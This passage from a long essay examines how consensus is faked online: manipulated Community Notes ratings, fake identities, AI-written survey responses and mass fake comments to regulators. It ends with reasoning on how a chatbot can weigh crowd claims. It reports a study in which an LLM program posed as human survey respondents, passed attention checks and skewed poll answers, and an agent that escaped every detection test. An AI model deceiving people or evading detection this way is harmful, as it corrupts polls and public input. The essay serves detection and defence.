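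The analysis also showed that an unhelpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score under the formula. If nearly all of a note's supporters lean one way, an unhelpful rating from someone further out on the same side makes the note look less partisan, so the formula attributes more of the praise to the note itself.

X has several safeguards on top of the formula:

- It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and it may discard their ratings.
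- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if a note then falls short.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. This does little against accounts that have already taken up positions on both sides.
- It now also recalculates scores using only ratings that X itself asked contributors for, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. X added this check as a result of the research.

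The last check works because an actor can't choose which accounts X will ask. Selvam and colleagues estimate that, without this check, manipulating one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the actor would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. That would deter a prankster more than a company or a government. An actor who reused the accounts would also risk exposing them.

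The 10.7% figure applies to the core formula without any of these safeguards. It also assumes nobody else rates the note afterwards, but a displayed note attracts new raters who may vote it down. The researchers didn't manipulate any notes on the live site. The full system is therefore probably harder to fool than the figure suggests, but the experiments don't show how much harder.

New accounts pose a related problem. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the formula treats people with few ratings as neutral, and neutral raters affect a note's score most. They propose giving more influence to people whose ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, track the estimated quality of notes. This greatly reduced the damage to targeted notes in their simulated attacks. But the quality estimates come from the same pool of ratings,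 and, as with Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, an account could gain influence by rating honestly and then use it to promote a lie.

### Hiding notes

Someone manipulating ratings may care more about hiding a correction than adding one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters were saboteurs, who rated honestly except on helpful notes from the side they opposed. When saboteurs made up about 20% of raters, the system hid every helpful note from the targeted side and treated the other side's notes much as before. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, saboteurs could hide 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of raters.

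X's code removes raters whose judgements match the final results less than two-thirds of the time. This filter caught most saboteurs while they were rare. In a version where the saboteurs voted down helpful notes from both sides, the filter failed once they reached about 12%, because they were changing the results that the filter compared them against.

The two studies make very different assumptions:

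| | Selvam and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Real ratings from X, plus simulated fakes | All simulated |
| Aim of the attack | Display one weak note | Hide one side's helpful notes |
| Attackers | Fewer than ten added ratings on a note | About 20% of all raters |
| Preparation | Accounts first build differing records | None |
| What counts as a good note | The system's own score | A true value set by the researchers |

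An actor might be able to hide a few chosen notes on X with only a handful of accounts for each, although neither study tested this. The simulation spread ratings over notes at random, so saboteurs who made up 20% of raters also supplied about 20% of the ratings on a typical note. The median note on X has 37 ratings, and 20% of those is seven or eight. Hiding notes looks far harder than promoting them when the 20% is applied to all of X's roughly one million raters, which gives about 200,000 accounts.

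Some people already recruit others to get notes hidden. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a displayed note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The request may not have been the cause, since *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that displaying a note can make later ratings more polarised. If the subscribers did cause it, a search for fake accounts would have found nothing wrong, because they were real people with real rating histories.

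### Correct claims that one side rejects

Agreement between opponents is harder to fake than a large number of votes, but it is an imperfect test of truth because both sides can share a mistake or one side can reject a fact. Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts with accurate notes, in which 74% of the posts never displayed the notes. Disagreement is one reason, and another is that many notes get too few ratings. Even in the simulation without saboteurs or polarisation, the system failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes. When every rater rated every note in a smaller test, it missed only 1.3%.

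Bridging works best on subjects where the two sides already have little to disagree about. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 213 million ratings and found that X had displayed 27.2% of notes about scams, 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines, and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Some of this gap may reflect the quality of the notes, but hardly anyone on either side defends scams such as fake cryptocurrency giveaways.

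Bridging also depends on knowing which divisions matter. X's formula places everyone on a single line that runs roughly from left to right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, largely unrelated to the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Suppose two conservatives, one who trusts health agencies and one who doesn't, both praise a note about vaccines. They have bridged a real disagreement, but the formula treats them as having the same viewpoint.

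A note can also unite left and right while dividing people over institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that caused little political disagreement, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding this second division to the formula wouldn't by itself get these notes displayed, because their scores stay low either way, and some may deserve low scores. X would have to decide whether a note must win over both sides of both divisions, which would be stricter than the present rule, or both sides of only one.

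Goyal and colleagues warn that extra lines may pick up noise, because a typical person rates fewer than 1% of notes. Selvam and colleagues add that the system might start bridging differences in humour or writing style. These are good reasons not to add lines freely, but the second line seems to be real. It reduced the model's error on ratings left out of its training by 6%, while a third line reduced it by only 0.3%.

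### Public input to AI developers

A developer could apply bridging to the ratings used in RLHF, since it can keep a record of each rater's choices. A chatbot that reads twelve comments about knives can't do this, because it doesn't know what the commenters thought of anything else. The clearest use of bridging by an AI developer so far is in asking the public how a model should behave.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation. They asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, using Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. It works in three steps:

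1. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements.
2. The software places people who vote alike close together, then divides them into opinion groups. Here it found two.
3. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together.

A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. If 86% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 60% of the smaller group does, it scores 0.60. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller, so about 86% of all participants would agree in either case. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, so only the first would have passed. They turned the chosen statements into written principles and trained a model to follow them. The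 model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

For questions like these, the developer wants to measure agreement, so it matters less that agreement isn't the same as truth. But multiplying the shares gives each group something close to a veto, and the result depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose 100 fake participants had joined and the software had put them in a third group. They could have cut a statement's score almost to zero by voting against it, even if all 1,002 real people supported it. A simple count would still have shown 91% support.

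Anthropic's main protection was restricting who could take part. A survey company recruited participants to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, and the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, and moderators removed duplicates and nonsense. These measures were mainly meant to improve the quality of the answers. The paper's main text reports no separate check for fake participants.

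OpenAI has also recruited people but hasn't described sorting them into opinion groups. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports a survey in which 1,000 Americans ranked and proposed priorities for AI safety. OpenAI agreed in 2023 to consider the results. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI changed some of its published rules for model behaviour as a result. Its account of the project lists several limitations, including the small sample and the requirement to read English, but doesn't mention fake participants or any check for them.

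## Can voices be tied to real people, or people be chosen instead of counted?

Rules that count, cap or bridge votes work better if each account belongs to a different person. Douceur asked how anyone could verify this on a network where participants know strangers only by their messages. Without an authority to vouch for identities, a system can only test strangers itself or rely on existing members to vouch for them.

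A test has to demand something that one actor couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute, but the weakest honest participant must also be able to pass. If an old phone can pass, an actor with 1,000 times the phone's computing power can pass as 1,000 people. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the actor doesn't need the extra power, because one phone can solve a puzzle for each account in turn.

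Vouching can make this worse. If a forum admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an actor who gets three accounts admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Members can do without an authority only if they all have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and each newcomer needs more members to vouch for them than there are dishonest members. Douceur called these conditions unrealistic. Many systems therefore depend on an authority without acknowledging it. A site that allows one account per phone number, for instance, depends on how freely phone companies hand out numbers.

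An entry fee is a similar test, with money as the resource. At $1 an account, a company might be willing to pay $10,000 for 10,000 fake accounts, while some honest people can't or won't pay anything. A refundable deposit is easier on honest users, but anyone running fake accounts also gets the money back unless someone detects the fakes.

### Trust graphs

A social network can also look at how its accounts are connected. An actor can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but can link one to a real person only if that person agrees. SybilGuard, a method from 2006, takes random walks along the links from two accounts, and one account accepts the other only if their walks meet. SybilRank, from 2012, starts with accounts known to be real, spreads trust outwards along their links for a few steps, and ranks every account by how much trust reaches it, adjusted for its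 number of links.

Suppose 10,000 real people have 20 links each, and ten of those 200,000 links lead to fake accounts. A walk that starts from a random real person has a 1 in 20,000 chance of crossing to the fakes at each step, or about 1 in 2,000 over ten steps. The chance is the same whether there are a hundred fakes or a million. Ramji and colleagues used the same principle when they followed payments outwards from parties a buyer already trusted.

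The protection depends on how well people judge whom to accept. If 2,000 of the connections led to fakes, a ten-step walk would have almost a 10% chance of crossing to one. The AI personas that Schroeder and colleagues describe, which join communities and remember past conversations, seem well suited to making such connections. Trust graphs can also mistake an honest newcomer with few friends for a fake. Like bridging, they are little use to a chatbot that sees only a few comments.

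### Proof of being one person

The remaining option is to have an authority after all, but to limit what it learns. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing which person. It could work as follows:

1. Someone shows an issuer, perhaps by appearing in person or presenting a physical document, that they are a real person who has not already received its credential.
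2. The issuer gives them a credential, which they keep on their phone.
3. When they join a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows they hold a valid credential without showing which one.
4. The website gives them a pseudonym that stays the same there but can't be matched with their pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

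A forum could then allow one verified account per person, and anyone it banned could not return under a new name. The scheme assumes that AI systems can't pass as people offline and can't forge the credentials. The second assumption depends on the strength of the cryptography.

Adler and colleagues would allow several issuers, so that people who distrust one could use another. If a website accepted credentials from five issuers, one person might have five voices there, which is still far better than one person having five thousand.

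An issuer could be a government that gives a credential to everyone with a tax number, or an organisation that relies on biometrics or people's social connections. Each would have to ensure that nobody gets two credentials. Douceur showed that trusted certification could eliminate fake identities, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he offered no method for limiting each person to one credential. Adler and colleagues also warn that credentials could exclude people, discourage free expression if users doubt their privacy, and give issuers too much power. If most websites required a credential, an issuer that wrongly refused one could shut a person out of much of the internet.

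A credential also can't show who is using it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher found people buying and selling survey-worker accounts on Facebook. People could rent out credentials in the same way, or let a program write under their names. Someone faking consensus would have to find and pay a new person for each extra voice. At $10 each, 1,000 voices would cost $10,000, and the people renting out their credentials would risk losing access to the site.

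The human checks that Reddit announced for suspicious accounts in March 2026 guarantee less than Adler and colleagues' credentials. At first they use passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit was also considering World ID, a credential based on a biometric scan. A passkey shows that someone can unlock a device, but not that they have only one account, so a marketer might pass the check for each of fifty accounts. The checks also don't show who wrote a comment, since Reddit still allows people to write posts with AI, as Slashdot notes.

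### Choosing whom to ask

Even with perfect credentials, the people who choose to answer an open poll may differ from those who don't. Random sampling deals with both fake accounts and self-selection by letting the pollster choose whom to ask.

Suppose a city has 100,000 addresses and a pollster draws 1,000 of them at random. An actor who controls 100 addresses can expect one to be in the sample. Sending in more answers doesn't help, because the pollster ignores anyone who wasn't drawn. In an open poll, the actor could submit at least 100 answers, and far more if the poll didn't check addresses.

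Low response rates weaken this protection. If only 5% of honest households reply but the actor always does, the pollster gets about 50 honest answers and one planted answer, so the planted share rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The honest households that reply may also differ from those that don't. And someone the pollster has chosen can still ask a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire. But *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI is a much greater threat when it can volunteer for a survey than when researchers pick the participants in advance, and that the threat almost disappears when researchers interview people face to face.

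Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for money. Pollsters can match the panel's respondents to the population by age, gender and region, but a fake respondent can make up all three.

### The AI survey-taker

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to show how well a fake respondent could do. It used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the program received an invented age, income, education, home state and party, and remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent.

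Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. The program made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts at these checks. When asked to type 17 if human or the first five digits of pi if a language model, the program always typed 17. It declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution.

Adding one instruction biased the program's answers. When asked about the 2028 presidential election, it chose the Republican 38.3% of the time without the instruction, 97.3% when Westwood instructed it to favour Republicans, and 1% when he instructed it to favour Democrats. The program still reported the party it had been assigned, so a pollster who checked the balance of parties would not have noticed the bias.

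Westwood then took seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small because the race was close. If 800 people in a poll support one candidate and 780 support the other, any 21 extra supporters reverse the lead, whether they are programs or bribed students. AI makes the extra supporters cheaper. Westwood's program cost about five cents per survey, while a standard survey might pay a respondent $1.50.

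An actor would also need accounts on the panel and invitations to the right poll. If a panel invited 1,600 of its 100,000 members at random and everyone replied, the actor would need about 1,300 accounts to get 21 programs into the poll. Westwood acknowledges this obstacle and thinks polls based on random phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

His critics consider the obstacle decisive. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time, which Westwood did not test. They also object that he withheld code. He says he withheld only the scripts that enter answers into a live survey, to prevent misuse. One of the critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but their argument about panels does not depend on those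 ties.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how many respondents on real platforms behaved like AI. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to see how often real people fail, then kept the five that caught AI agents and rarely flagged humans. The table shows the share of respondents who failed at least one of those five.

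| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text, so the figures aren't exact rates of AI use. But they show that the choice of platform matters a lot.

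The best test examined how respondents typed. Westwood's program could imitate typing, including typos and corrections, but to save time he had generated most of his results without that feature. When Zhang and colleagues gave commercial AI agents an improved version of his prompt and let them work alone, the tests detected every one. They also detected every agent that outside experts had built without seeing the survey.

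One agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues infer that few such agents are taking surveys, because they would lose money. That is a good argument about people who want the payment, but it hardly applies to someone who wants to change a poll. At $6.23 each, 52 answers would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting accounts.

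Surveys that anyone can open from a link are the most exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. By contrast, a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, though it flagged about 16% of those from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

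Westwood advises researchers to ask panel companies how often they recheck members' identities and how many surveys each member may take. For important work, he suggests choosing respondents by address or interviewing them in person. He warns against relying on ever harder trick questions, which could exclude people with less education or those answering in a second language. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly, since knowing them in advance allowed an agent to escape detection.

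### Fake comments to government

US federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite anyone to comment before they adopt it. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that it puts more weight on the substance of distinct arguments. Journalists and politicians still often treat the total as a measure of opinion, which gives people a reason to inflate it.

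The largest known case came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Both sides benefited from fake comments. A repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them, and a single college student submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The industry paid marketing firms more than $4 million to collect comments, or roughly 50 cents each. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

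One comment supporting repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New York man who had died seven years earlier, according to an extract from the attorney general's report in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*. Checking that names belonged to real people might not have exposed comments like this, but requiring a credential that only the named person could use would have made them much harder to submit.

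In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators had detected the scheme because it was crude, and that AI would make it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments on the same scale. A later California case shows how hard it can be to establish what happened. In June 2025, the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

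Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. That is alarming, but it isn't enough to establish how many comments were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who had never written may have been more likely to reply. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so the total could be explained if about 4% of them had agreed to send a message. It is not clear how the campaign used AI.

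The headline's claim that the comments "swayed" the decision also goes further than the evidence. Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly had an influence, but nearly 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The agency is now considering requiring commenters to prove they are human.

Someone can inflate a total without inventing any people. Until September 2026, the federal website Regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file to a comment how many people it represented, and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a proposal about public land, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had already cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants,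 for which the site had posted only 164,654. The government removed the question but has not corrected the old totals, so an AI system that looks them up could still repeat them.

### What a summary of comments should count

US agencies have begun experimenting with AI to make rules. Former officials warn that courts could overturn the results, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Summarising public comments is an obvious use for AI, since Regulations.gov posted an average of 1.52 million a year on proposed rules between 2016 and 2025, up from about 279,000 a year in the previous eight years. Marcum and Paine attribute much of the volume to a few proposals that attract organised campaigns.

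A summary that ranks themes by how often they appear would put the largest campaign first. If 9,000 of 10,000 comments ask an agency to drop a rule because of its cost, and one engineer explains that the rule would make a valve unsafe, the engineer's comment may disappear. Yet it could be the most useful one. It would be better for the summary to report different kinds of information separately:

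- **Arguments:** each distinct argument once, with the best evidence anyone gave for it. Twenty thousand rewordings of the argument about cost would still be one argument, so the summary wouldn't need to know who wrote them.
- **First-hand reports:** how many people describe the same experience, and whether the agency has confirmed that they exist and observed it separately. If 300 nurses report that a device fails, the number matters as evidence, and fake nurses would distort it.
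- **Campaigns:** how many comments arrived through each organised campaign, without presenting the total as a share of the public.

The last of these requires care with the source data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. For a recent rule about which waters federal law protects, it received 121,798 comments but had posted only 2,095, including 47 letters that each represented a mass campaign. An AI system that read only the posted comments would greatly underestimate the campaigns' size. Counting arguments also doesn't remove the incentive to flood an agency, because someone can use AI to generate hundreds of different weak arguments that staff must assess.

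Some would object that the number of comments was a poor measure of public opinion even before fake comments. Suppose 70% of a town's 100,000 residents support a new bus lane and the rest oppose it. If 2% of opponents comment but only 0.2% of supporters do, the town receives 600 comments against and 140 in favour. About 81% of the comments oppose the lane, though every one is genuine. A large number of responses doesn't make the count reliable either. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its presidential poll and predicted a win for Alf Landon, who then lost in 46 of the 48 states.

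The objection is right about percentages, and removing every fake comment would not turn a comment box into a poll. But the number of comments used to be some evidence of how many people cared, because writing a letter took effort. Six hundred letters against a bus lane suggested that several hundred people cared about it, even if most of the town disagreed. When one actor can write 600 letters in a few minutes, the count is no longer good evidence that several hundred people care.

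A poll also can't replace open comments. Suppose ten of the town's residents know that the planned route crosses an unsafe bridge. A random sample of 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and the pollster might not ask about bridges. Open comments give all ten a chance to speak, and an engineer can check the bridge however many people mention it.

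## What should an AI system do and say when it cannot tell?

An AI system often has only a question and some posts of unknown origin, and it has to answer anyway. It can work through the problem in six steps:

1. Decide whether agreement is evidence for the answer or is itself the answer.
2. Trace the reports back to their sources.
3. Estimate what the agreement would cost to fake, and who would gain from it.
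4. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the crowd.
5. Decide how much weight the agreement still has, and whether that is enough to act on.
6. Word the answer to match.

### Forty posts praising a supplement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement helps people sleep. The chatbot finds forty enthusiastic posts and no clinical trial, and one company sells the product.

The question is about what the supplement does, so the posts are evidence. If the user had asked what share of customers like it, the posts couldn't show this, because nobody knows how many customers stayed silent. "Is it any good?" could mean either, and the chatbot can address both in two sentences instead of guessing which one the user meant.

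Suppose 25 of the posts repeat a claim from the seller's website that users get 40% more deep sleep. Six more only repeat one video's claims, and the other nine describe the writer's own nights. The praise then has at most 11 origins: the website, the video and nine people. There could be only one, since the seller could have made the video and written the nine posts. The chatbot should also trace claims instead of whole posts, because someone who copied the 40% figure may have slept better too, and a strict instruction to count each source once would discard that.

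Vijeh found a price of $9.99 for a Reddit comment, so forty posts would cost about $400. A seller who makes $20 on a bottle would recover that with twenty sales. So the posts would be worth faking, but that doesn't show that anyone faked them. Almost every claim about a product benefits somebody, so a system that rejected claims whenever it found a motive would reject nearly all of them.

A motive to plant posts limits how much they can count as evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone would plant posts like these even if the supplement did nothing. Then, as with any set of posts that one actor may have written, they can't multiply the odds that the supplement works by more than 5, however many there are.

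The chatbot next looks for evidence other than the posts, such as trials of the main ingredient, laboratory tests of the capsules or the record of similar products. Suppose it finds only that one in twenty untested sleep supplements works. The forty posts could raise the probability that this one works from 5% to at most 21%.

Even honest posts might not raise it that far. Many people who sleep badly sleep better a few weeks later whatever they take, and those who don't improve have less reason to write about it. If 10,000 people bought the supplement, forty of them would probably post praise whether or not it worked. The posts should hardly change the chatbot's answer either way, so it doesn't need to settle whether they are fake.

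### Forty complaints about a side effect

Now suppose forty people write within a year that a prescription drug damaged their hearing, but no regulator, hospital or manufacturer has acknowledged the problem. A system that believed only institutions would treat these complaints the same way as the praise for the supplement.

Coincidence could also explain the complaints, but the chatbot can check that explanation. Suppose one person in 10,000 suddenly loses hearing each year for unrelated reasons. If two million people take the drug, about 200 of them would lose hearing by chance, so 40 complaints would mean little. If only 200,000 people take it, about 20 would, so 40 complaints would be more than chance would explain, even if everyone affected had posted.

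It also means less here that no trial has found the problem. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, a trial that gave the supplement to 300 people would have only about a 26% chance of including a case. A trial of that size could well detect a useful effect on sleep, and the seller has good reason to run one.

A rival manufacturer or a law firm looking for clients could gain from faking the complaints. Suppose the chance of planted posts is again 20%, and that 2% of drugs of this type damage hearing. With 200,000 people taking the drug, the complaints could raise the probability that it damages hearing from 2% to at most 9%. If they only tripled the odds, the probability would still reach about 6%. Details would help more than further complaints. A report would point to the drug if the patient's hearing faded days after the first dose, recovered when they stopped taking it and faded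 again when they restarted, though a faker could invent that too.

### Being fooled and dismissing real people

In these examples, the supplement's benefit is more likely to be real than the drug's side effect. The chatbot should still mention the side effect and not recommend the supplement, because accepting a false claim and dismissing real people who are right would do different amounts of harm.

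Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and D the cost of ignoring it if it is true. The expected loss, meaning the cost multiplied by its chance of occurring, is (1 − p)F for acting and pD for ignoring. Acting is the better choice when

p > F / (F + D).

The costs in the table are invented, and only the ratio between the two in each row matters.

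| Possible action | Cost if the claim is false | Cost of ignoring it if true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a restaurant | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Suggest the supplement in place of prescribed treatment | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Advise a patient to ask a doctor about hearing loss | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Advise a patient to stop taking the drug | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Tell voters that a polling place has moved | 30 | 10 | 75% |

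For the supplement, 21% is far below the required probability. For the complaints, 6% or 9% is enough to justify a question to a doctor but far too low to justify advice to stop the drug. The required probability depends on the action as much as on the claim. If 9 of every 100 such sets of complaints were right, ignoring all 100 would lead to a loss of 180 on this scale, and mentioning them all would lead to a loss of 91.

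For the political claim, the system can also check. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the polling place has moved. Telling voters that it has moved has an expected loss of 12, and saying nothing has an expected loss of 6. If looking at the election office's website adds a loss of 1, the system should look before it answers. A claim that most residents oppose a new law is about agreement itself, which only something like a random poll can measure.

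A chatbot gives similar answers to many people, which multiplies the harm from both errors by the same factor. But a larger audience also makes a successful fake more valuable, so someone is more likely to attempt one.

The system should keep its estimate of how likely a claim is to be true separate from how likely the claim must be before the system acts on it. Calling a claim improbable because acting on it would be dangerous misreports the evidence. If a chatbot finds no good evidence that a supplement works, it can say so, but it has no grounds for saying that the supplement doesn't work.

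### The case against heavy discounting

If an AI system waits for evidence from outside the crowd, it gives power to whoever produces that evidence. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The public is also sometimes right before official bodies are. In early 2021, many women wrote online that their periods had become heavier after a COVID vaccine. In October 2022, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a possible side effect of the two mRNA vaccines. Anti-vaccine campaigns existed, but a system that treated these women's posts as part of one would have been wrong.

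If institutions have been captured, an AI system can still look for unofficial evidence from outside the crowd, such as a laboratory measurement, a leaked memo or a doctor's case notes. It can also ask who gains from an institution's claims, which is a reason to trust a committee funded by cigarette makers less. These checks help less where nobody has investigated. People with a rare disease may have only their own accounts to offer, so they lose the most when an AI system discounts accounts that may be synthetic.

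People remember the outsiders who were right first better than the many who were wrong. That is a reason not to believe every outsider's claim, but it doesn't justify leaving them all out. Even a 5% chance that the complaints about hearing loss were right would have been enough reason to mention them.

A system that can't tell whether posts are synthetic should not call anyone a bot. Doing so may silence real people, and the Telegram experiment showed that the label can be applied far more often to some groups than to others. The system can instead say that it couldn't confirm where the posts came from, which is true whether they are honest or planted. Readers may still take this as an accusation, particularly if the system says it only about opinions of one kind, so it should use the same sentence for praise and for complaints.

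Heavy discounting can also help the people it is meant to stop. Suppose a manufacturer adds 400 clumsy fake complaints about its product to the 40 real ones. If the system dismisses the whole subject because some posts look fake, it ignores the real complaints too, which helps the manufacturer. The system should instead give the suspicious posts no weight in either direction and judge the others as before. If it can't separate them, it should at least avoid treating fake support as evidence against a claim, because other people may hold that claim sincerely. For example, real residents opposed data centres alongside fake accounts.

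### Putting the answer into words

A chatbot that says "People agree that it improves sleep" is claiming that real people wrote the posts and that they agree, but it knows neither. "Several posts say it improves sleep" is accurate, but many readers will assume several customers wrote them. A better answer would be: "Forty posts praise this supplement. Most repeat claims from the seller's website or one video, and the origin of the others is unclear. A search found no clinical trial, so there is no good evidence yet that it works."

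If the chatbot says how many sources there are, it should write "at most 11 separate sources". Writing "11 independent sources" would imply that the posts have no links between them, when the chatbot has only failed to find any.

The experiments on the illusion of consensus give an AI system some reason to say outright that it can't tell where posts came from, because readers often missed the difference between one source and several until the researchers made it clear. If the system only listed forty links, readers would have to notice for themselves that the links might share a source. The experiments used sets of articles, though, so we can only guess how people would respond to a chatbot that told them the origin of some posts was unclear.

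Readers could also overreact. A note about reprints led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject true claims along with false ones, and people might do the same if an answer merely warned them about manipulation. It is safer to state what the source is and what it can support. This also matters when the reader is another AI program, which may act on the answer. A single line claiming agreement made the Llama model that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested much easier to mislead.

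A system should decline to give a figure that the posts can't provide, such as the share of customers who are satisfied. It may also have to decline to make a recommendation when wrongly trusting the posts and wrongly dismissing them would both do serious harm and it has no way to check them. But it can still describe the evidence. A patient who asks a chatbot whether a drug causes hearing loss has to decide whether to take tonight's pill, and "nobody knows" is little help. The chatbot can tell the patient that there are unconfirmed reports and that it's best to ask a doctor or pharmacist before stopping the drug. It can also mention the medicines regulator's reporting scheme, whose staff can follow up individual cases, which no one can do with anonymous posts.

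### What developers' published norms cover

A web page can mislead a model by giving it orders or false evidence. Developers have addressed orders directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Under it, Claude should treat instructions in "conversational inputs", which include search results and documents, as information and not as commands.

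OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Mowshowitz writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version ranked untrusted data last and that the model ignored it by default. These rules should stop a post that orders the chatbot to recommend a pill, but they don't help with forty posts that only report better sleep.

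Askell and colleagues ask for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". That advice is about websites, but planted posts may appear on a forum where most members are honest. Reports from Claude's subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of a task, also count as conversational inputs, so the main agent is free to notice when five subagents agree because they all read the same posts.

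Several other principles in the constitution apply to the two cases. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where official scientific or government bodies disagree, which would let it mention the hearing loss before a regulator does. They forbid creating false impressions through technically true statements, which would rule out "several posts say" if Claude had good reason to think one person wrote them all. They also list considerations for weighing a possible harm, including its probability, severity and reversibility, which an expected-loss comparison would quantify. They reject both vagueness meant to avoid controversy and the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

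In one of their examples, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the assumption clear. They advise more care with alternative medicine, where people could be harmed. By the same reasoning, a user who asks only what people online think of a supplement should probably also hear about the missing trial.

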